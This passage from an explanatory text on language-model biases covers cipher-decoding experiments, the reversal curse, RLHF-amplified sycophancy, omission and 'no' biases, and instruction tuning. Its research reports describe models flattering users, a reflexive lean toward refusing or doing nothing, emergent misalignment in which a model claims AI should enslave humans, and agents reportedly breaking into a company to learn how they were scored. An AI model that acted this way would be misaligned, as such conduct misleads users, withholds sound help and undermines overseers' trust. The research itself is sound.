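McCoy and colleagues built on Anderson's three factors to develop the teleological approach (from the Greek *telos*, "goal"), which starts from the task that shaped a system. Most tests of AI start instead from an ability that people want, such as decoding ciphers. A tester might encode some ordinary sentences and find that a model decodes most of them. This test would miss a weakness that appears only with improbable sentences, because those are rare in ordinary writing.

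McCoy and colleagues predicted that, on tasks with one right answer, a model would do better when that answer was probable text, and better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect. None of these factors would affect a program that just applied the rule. McCoy and colleagues accept that explanations based on a system's goal can mislead. Such explanations are easy to invent after the results are known, so it matters that these predictions could have failed.

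### When a common answer beats a correct one

The main prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is. In a cipher that moves each letter 13 places, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". A model that applied the cipher perfectly would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so how common "own" is would not matter. But a network that learned the cipher from examples usually gives "own" some chance, so how common the word is can affect the network's answer.

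Suppose that what the model has learned about the cipher makes "owl" 100 times as likely as "own", but the rest of the sentence, about a bridge of someone's own, makes "own" 1,000 times as likely as "owl". Combined, these make the wrong answer, "own", 10 times as likely as "owl". The table shows how the result changes as the model learns the cipher better.

| How strongly the fit favours the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer if it is 1,000 times rarer | If both answers are equally common |
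|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 9% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

Better learning removes errors on common answers long before it removes errors on rare ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem of predicting text has this form, so a model that solves it well should behave as if it combined the two factors, even if it doesn't calculate them separately.

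This habit is sound for predicting text. If a sentence about a bridge contains a typing error, "own" is usually the better guess. The habit becomes a cognitive bias when the norm is to apply the cipher exactly. Similar reasoning could explain why models favour believable conclusions over logical ones.

A model may also never learn a rare task well, because training corrects errors only in proportion to how often they occur. Training therefore does far more to improve a model on a common cipher than on a rare one, even though both follow the same procedure.

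### Probable and improbable answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. They took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length. The example became a sentence about dogs climbing a jungle. They then made very improbable versions by shuffling most of the words. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer.

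| Task | Ordinary sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin, which moves a word's first consonants to the end and adds "ay" | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Tokenisation, which hides the letters inside words, is unlikely to explain these gaps. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and two of the tasks involve moving whole words.

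The models also erred toward plausible text, as predicted. In another test, the researchers changed one word of each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, then encoded the result. When decoding, both models restored the plausible word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 changed "owl" back to "own" in "a bridge of their owl", and "otters" back to "others" in "collaborate with otters". It could barely decode anything written in a 10-place cipher, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

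Comparing encoding with decoding gives particularly clear evidence because they are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 per cent. The output is English when it decodes but a string of letters that almost never occurs in text when it encodes.

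As predicted, the probability of the input had less effect than the probability of the output. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 per cent of ordinary sentences and 11 per cent of shuffled ones, but in three other tasks the input made no significant difference. In some counting tasks, the models did slightly better with improbable inputs, which the theory did not predict. Input probability mattered most when the model had to recall the answer from memory. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23 per cent of the least mentioned.

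### Common and rare tasks

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the ordinary sentences when the cipher moved letters by 1, 3 or 13 places, and fewer than 3 per cent for every other distance. These three ciphers are the most common in internet text. Moving letters by one place is the simplest way to explain how such ciphers work, Julius Caesar used three places, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The distance itself cannot explain the results, because GPT-4's accuracy was 82 per cent for one place, 2 per cent for two and 76 per cent for three.

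However, frequency does not explain the whole pattern. The 13-place cipher is the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text, but GPT-4 did better with the one-place and three-place ciphers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents.

GPT-4 showed the same kind of contrast in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, in 33 per cent of cases, but it never succeeded in multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It did better on the temperature conversion when the instructions mentioned temperature, although the calculation was the same.

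Sorting helps check whether GPT-4 does worse on rare tasks just because they are harder. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. Ascending and descending numerical order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82 per cent for ascending and 80 per cent for descending, so sorting backwards is not always harder for the model.

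### Models that work through the steps

These experiments mostly required an immediate answer. A model writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones, so an early guess can make the rest of the answer wrong. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, a pen and a pencil cost 2.50 dollars together, and the pen is 2 dollars cheaper than the pencil. GPT-4 said the pen costs 1.25 dollars when it had to answer before explaining, and correctly said 25 cents when it explained first. People are tempted to subtract 2 from 2.50 and say 50 cents.

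Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps made it much better at decoding ciphers, but it still did best on common ciphers and probable sentences. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

Task frequency affected o1 much less than GPT-4. o1 formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words in 100 per cent of cases and from the second letters in 99.9 per cent, compared with 76 and 3 per cent for GPT-4. But scores this high leave little room for a difference to show. On a harder sorting task that used only words starting with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with the 13-place cipher than with the 12-place one when the answers were improbable.

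On ciphers, the answer's probability affected o1's accuracy at least as much as GPT-4's. o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour probable text while writing its reasoning, or may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

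Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which wrote out the letter changes before giving its answer. The table shows how many of 25 texts of each type it decoded perfectly.

| Places moved | English words | Random nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 17 | 8 |

GPT-4o could set out the rule correctly but often failed to apply it. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table of letter changes as well as the answer, its tables were correct. But for a shift of nine places, only 2 per cent of its answers were right across encoding and decoding combined.

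More recent models make fewer mistakes on simple tasks of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes with or without reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the errors, but the test used only five items and did not compare common answers with rare ones, so it does not show whether the remaining errors still favour common answers.

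It is therefore uncertain how much an answer's probability affects the best models of 2026. If the calculation with "owl" and "own" is right, the effect should persist mainly when a task is hard enough to leave the model unsure and its correct answer looks unlikely. A model can avoid the effect by writing and running a decoding program, which treats every string of letters alike.

### Facts that work in one direction

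GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Some facts always gave the name first, others always gave the description first, and a third set appeared in both orders so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

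| Order in training | Correct when the question followed the same order | Correct when it reversed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one when it was prompted with the description. Larger models and more data did not help. But when the prompt itself contained the fact, GPT-3 could reverse it almost every time. The model can therefore follow the logic, and the failure lies in what it stores during training.

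The training objective may explain the failure. If a sentence puts the name "Uriah Hawthorne" before a description, the model predicts the name before it has seen the description, then predicts the description from the name. Training makes it better at predicting the description from the name, but never penalizes it for failing to find the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues offer this explanation only as a sketch. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the failure partly to the objective.

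The evidence from real celebrities is weaker. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when the researchers gave it the parents it had named, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time. They had selected these pairs because GPT-4 could name the parent, which exaggerates the contrast. They also did not know how often each order appeared in its training text, where an article about a film star probably mentions the star first.

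More text does not easily solve the problem, because most facts appear only a few times. Suppose that each mention of a fact has a 10 per cent chance of using the less common order. A fact mentioned 50 times has a 99.5 per cent chance of appearing in that order at least once, but a fact mentioned twice has only a 19 per cent chance. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because mentions are spread so unevenly across facts. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their original order. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained only forwards, and no worse on standard tasks when both had the same data.

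### What changing the objective changes

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training objectives more directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. A masked language model fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so it sometimes has to predict a name from the description that follows. Models of this type correctly answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, while a model trained only to predict the next token scored near zero. The models also differed in structure, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

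Another method kept the usual left-to-right structure. The researchers put a copy of each sentence, with parts blanked out, before the full sentence and trained the model to predict the full one. When the name was blanked out, the model had already read the description before it had to predict the name. The method raised the model's score on the celebrities to 45.0 per cent. When the blanks never covered the name, reversed accuracy fell to zero for both types of model.

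The reversal curse therefore depends on what the model has to predict during training, even when the facts are the same. This makes it a causal constraint that engineers can change. Changing the objective and rearranging the data have much the same effect here, since with rearranged data the model still predicts the next token and the description only comes earlier.

However, the models that passed the test may have stored each fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the two had very different internal representations, but they looked only for simple, linear connections, so a more complicated link could exist. If the models did store them separately, the new objective corrected their answers without giving them the human habit of connecting the two directions.

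### People also favour the familiar

People make errors that resemble many of these. McCoy and colleagues cite research in which people often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expect people would also change "owl" back to "own". In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to produce words that met a spelling or sound rule, and a word's frequency was the best predictor of how often either produced it. The effect was nearly the same size for both (standardised coefficients of 0.34 for people and 0.37 for Claude).

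*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) examined everyday reasoning and found that, across 42 models, people tended to be more accurate on the questions where the models leaned more strongly towards the right answer. The relationship barely changed when the researchers accounted for how common the wording was, so a shared preference for common phrases can't fully explain it.

But neither study covers the case that matters most here, in which someone knows an exact rule and has time to apply it. McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, though they suspect that people share most of these sensitivities to a lesser degree.

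In a fair test, people would learn the cipher and decode the same sentences with paper and plenty of time. If their accuracy fell even slightly when the answers were improbable, the models' bias would differ from theirs only in size. If only the models' mistakes depended on probability, the difference would be one of kind under those conditions. Comparing people using paper with GPT-4 answering at once would be unfair, since someone decoding in their head would probably also guess whole words from a few letters. The results for o1 are more informative because it could work through the steps and still did much worse on improbable answers.

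The reversal curse is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind. People also find it harder to recall things backwards (most recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse), so the bias has a human counterpart if it is described broadly, as an effect of order on memory. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found, in which learning a fact in one order gives no help at all in recalling it in the other.

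People may be the unusual ones in this respect. Berglund and colleagues mention research in which other primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned. The human tendency to reverse what we learn is itself an inductive bias, and it can lead to mistakes. Someone who learns that all the poisonous mushrooms in a wood are red may wrongly conclude that all the red ones are poisonous.

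## Fine-tuning and rewards chosen by developers

Pretraining makes a language model's output more like what people write. Fine-tuning then shifts that output towards what the developers want, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the biases the model learned from human text.

If developers train a model on example answers in which the assistant recommends caution, cautious replies become more probable in similar conversations.

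Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements instead. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers replace some of them with the judgements of another language model. They may write down principles, such as honesty, and have that model decide which answer follows them better, or they may have it grade answers with a rubric that lists what earns points. This kind of judgement is needed for answers that a program can't check, like advice about a quarrel, but not for algebra problems.

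### How a small preference grows

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 56 of 100 raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The usual kind of reward model scores the agreeing answer higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(56/44), or 0.24.

Training balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for the best compromise:

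new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β sets how much the reward counts. The table shows what happens if the original model gave each answer a probability of 50 per cent.

| β | Probability that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 99% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the split among the raters, and at higher values it exaggerates that split. The result also depends on the original model. If it had learned the facts well and agreed 1 per cent of the time, training at β = 10 would raise this to only 10 per cent.

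With more possible answers, light and heavy training can have opposite effects. Suppose the model corrects the user half the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely agreeing answers. For nine of these, 55 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing answer to the correction. The tenth is so fawning that 95 in 100 prefer the correction. Agreeing therefore gets a lower reward on average than correcting, and very light training (β = 0.1) lowers the share of agreeing answers to 49.8 per cent. Heavy training (β = 10) raises it to 87 per cent, because the model has dropped the fawning answer and kept the nine that raters preferred.

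These figures assume unlimited ratings and perfect training, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than predict how real models behave. Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They added a user's false belief to questions with known answers, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

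They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Choosing from more answers therefore made the model more or less truthful, depending on whether the reward favoured agreement.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised the same argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. A user who hesitantly suggested a wrong answer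 could lower Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data on human preferences to see whether raters encourage sycophancy. They described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choice, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, the size of the preference in the two-answer example. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

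In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that such failures come from giving too much weight to short-term preferences in training.

Newer evidence complicates the case against the raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement is not always sycophantic, since users are often right. They used an automatic grader on three collections of preferences to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92 per cent of the time.

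| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and find that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

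This is good evidence that raters do not want flattery everywhere, but weaker evidence that ratings do not cause sycophancy, because the researchers trained no models on these collections. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections, and training can enlarge a preference of that size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model might also learn from cases where the user was right that agreement is rewarded in general.

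They trained models with automatic graders. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value and another for its opposite, following instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still gave credit for avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

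After 1,000 steps of training with rubrics for the values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent after training with rubrics for their opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not that most rubrics do.

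Sycophancy also depends on what a trained model is told about the user. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent.

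People also flatter those whose approval they need, so sycophancy in models differs from human sycophancy mainly in degree. Models vary widely in how sycophantic they are, which suggests that learning from human text or ratings does not make sycophancy unavoidable.

### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. In the nine that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. The models usually endorsed doing nothing in these, and they showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal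 harm from doing nothing.

In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, the researchers confirmed the omission bias and found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however they phrased the question. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A system with only an omission bias would say "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it, because staying means changing nothing. A system that leans towards "no" may reject both, so its advice depends on the wording.

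According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. People can also lean towards one answer regardless of the question, and in conversation they often lean towards "yes" out of politeness or a wish to agree. The models' bias, which Cheung and colleagues describe as not found in people, is therefore closer to a reversed or enlarged human bias than to a new kind of bias.

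To find the source of both biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on data on people's behaviour in psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot showed both biases strongly and the other two did not.

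In the published paper, Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. They call their support for this "some evidence", which is a fair description of a comparison within one family of models. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, does not mention this experiment in its abstract, and exempts GPT-4o from the tendency to say "no".

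A base model may show no bias simply because it doesn't treat the text as a question to answer. This is less likely for Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychologists' questions. The result therefore suggests that the content of chatbot training, rather than fine-tuning as such, causes the bias, though it doesn't show which examples or ratings were responsible.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Cheung and colleagues repeated their findings across different dilemmas, which makes them more credible than a single test would.

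Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver steps in. If a model says "no" to acting in both versions, the deer is left to suffer in the first and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

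| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion parameters) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

In each family, the larger model had the lower rate, but size may not be the cause, since the two models' training can differ in other ways. All the models in the table were fine-tuned, so being a chatbot does not by itself determine how strong the bias is. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6.3 per cent, but its answer to both versions was "yes" in 22.7 per cent of cases, which is the opposite inconsistency.

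Doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no" in this test, so a model that said "no" to everything would score 100 per cent even if it had no bias towards inaction. The test therefore cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues distinguished. The researchers had also selected dilemmas that were likely to reveal the bias. The average rate was about 30 per cent on these and 17 per cent on a random sample of all their valid dilemmas. The study shows that the pattern occurs in many models. It had no human participants, so it cannot show that the pattern is stronger in models than in people.

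### Biases before and after instruction tuning

Training on instructions and good replies, without any ratings, can also strengthen biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. One test was for the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. People often prefer a sure 3,000 dollars to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. But if the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, they tend to choose the 4,000. Both chances have been divided by four, so the better option has not changed.

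The score is the share of answers that choose the 3,000 dollars when it is certain, minus the share that choose it when it is not. The researchers also measured belief bias, separately for valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. The OLMo figures in the table come from the later study by Itzhak and colleagues.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
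|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OLMo, base | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OLMo, fine-tuned | −0.13 | −0.32 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning increased all three scores in the first three families. The GPT-3.5 version in the table was also trained on human feedback. A version with instruction tuning alone scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, so the human feedback may have added to the bias. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option makes a similar but better one more attractive.

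Part of the increase may come from ability, since a base model that cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones also scores near zero. The researchers also had to test the base models differently, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, because these models tended to reply with more questions.

### Swapping the instructions

In the later study, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model's biases depend more on its pretraining or on its fine-tuning examples. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collection of instructions that belonged to each. They fine-tuned each model separately on each collection, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations, and measured 32 biases. Biases should be similar among models trained on the same instructions if the examples matter more, and among versions of the same base model if pretraining does.

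To compare these possibilities, the researchers used the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of points fits a proposed grouping. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average for all the models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

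| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretraining | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instructions | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models grouped more closely by pretraining than by instructions, but both groupings were weak. Models with the same pretraining were about 11 per cent closer to one another than to the rest, and models with the same instructions about 4 per cent. Only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant. In a finer comparison, which used thousands of separate scenarios, the scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instructions. Both were significant, so the instructions had some effect.

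With their usual instructions, OLMo scored below zero on the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, while T5 scored above zero on both. After the instructions were swapped, most versions of each model still showed these biases in their original direction.

In this experiment, "pretraining" covers differences between OLMo and T5 in training text, size, architecture and objective. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text and has separate parts for reading and writing. Any of these differences could have produced the grouping.

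Itzhak and colleagues reduced this problem with a second comparison, using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on one of two collections of conversations. Both models have about seven billion parameters, a similar structure and the same next-token objective. The fine-tuned versions still grouped by pretraining, so the pattern does not require a large difference in architecture or objective. The comparison also addresses the concern that the main experiment trained only a small add-on to each network, because the fine-tuning of these versions trained all their parameters. It does not show which feature of pretraining matters.

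The findings need not conflict with those of Cheung and colleagues, who compared a model with and without chatbot training, whereas the swap compared two collections of instructions. Fine-tuning could change a bias greatly even if it hardly mattered which of these collections was used. For example, OLMo's score for invalid arguments went from 0.00 to 0.53.

A cause also appears more important when an experiment varies it more. Both collections taught models to follow instructions helpfully. Centaur started from the same family of models, but its training data differed much more from ordinary chatbot training, and its biases differed too. The swap also involved no human ratings or rewards, so it provides little evidence about sycophancy. Together, the experiments suggest that fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a bias, while pretraining influences its direction.

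### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security.

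One possible explanation is that a model trained on human text has learned to predict many kinds of writer, and treats the examples as evidence about which one to imitate. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious rather than honest, and that a malicious assistant is 25 times as likely to hide a security hole. Three examples of hidden holes multiply the odds by 25³, or 15,625, making a malicious assistant about 16 times as likely as an honest one. If the user had asked for the holes, both assistants would have provided them, so the odds would not change.

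Later work supports this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more malicious, and weakening it made them less so.

In this case, narrow training seems to have made the model more like a kind of character already found in human writing. Developers might not foresee the change, but people can recognise the result as a villain from fiction. However, the researchers asked questions meant to reveal malice, so they could have missed a change for which people have no name. Hiding a flaw from a customer is also something people do and write about, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers rewarded behaviour that no human character has ever shown.

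### A preference for text by models

Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, tested whether language models favour text written by language models. The models chose between products, scientific papers or films using descriptions written by people or by a model. They picked the option with the model-written description more often than human judges did. The human comparison matters because the models might have preferred those descriptions for their quality.

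Fine-tuning may have produced this preference by enlarging one that human raters already had, though the preference could also be a difference in kind. If raters slightly prefer a polished, well-organised style, training can produce a model that writes in that style nearly all the time. A model with the same training may also favour that style when it judges other texts.

A preference that depends on patterns in the text that people cannot notice, like the invisible patterns that image networks use, would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind. Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions would help show whether ratings are the cause. This matters in practice because a model used as an automatic grader can pass its preference on to the next model through the reward.

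### Choosing a reward and choosing a bias

Developers choose the examples and rewards used in fine-tuning, and many of the resulting biases are side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A model can also come to focus on how it is scored. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored.

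Developers have more control over a bias they can measure. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction to the reward that prevents an increase in sycophancy is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. In the two-answer example, subtracting 0.24 from the score of the agreeing answer would keep the model at its original 50 per cent. But developers would need to detect such agreement reliably during training. If the detector misses subtle forms, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact, training can shift the model towards them.

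Ordinary ratings miss biases that appear only when someone compares two answers. One rater may find a model's advice against leaving a call reasonable, and another may find its advice against staying on the call reasonable, but neither sees that the model has contradicted itself. Maier, one of the researchers behind the dilemma experiments, therefore told Dolan that developers need psychologists' methods for detecting inconsistency in addition to ratings.

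Even a developer who could remove every known bias would have to decide which to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's shortcuts often work well, and considers judging each bias by how well it performs in the world. The choice can depend on how the system is used. A bias towards inaction may be sensible in a chatbot that knows little about the user's situation, but dangerous in a system that decides when to raise an alarm.

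As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reward can strengthen only answers that the original model sometimes gives, even if they are very rare at first. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, suppose that an answer has a probability of one in a million and that its advantage in reward, multiplied by β, is 10. Training raises its probability to about 2 per cent. If developers then repeat the training with the new model as the starting point, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. Human text therefore restrains a model much less after several rounds of such training than after one, if the reward keeps favouring the same unusual answer.

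## Having no body

A chatbot can describe the smell of a rose although it has never smelled one. People learn about roses partly by seeing, smelling and touching them, so a system without a body might think about roses differently. Arguments about this often treat three separate claims as one: that words mean nothing to a system without a body, that its concepts differ from ours, and that its biases differ from ours.

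### Meaning, concepts and biases

Grounding is the connection between words and the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how words get this connection. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more unknown words, and looking those up eventually leads back to the same words. A reader who already knows about boats and masts can learn "ketch" from a definition, but this indirect grounding depends on words people have connected directly to things through their senses and movements. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) argues that ChatGPT has no direct grounding and does not understand what it writes.

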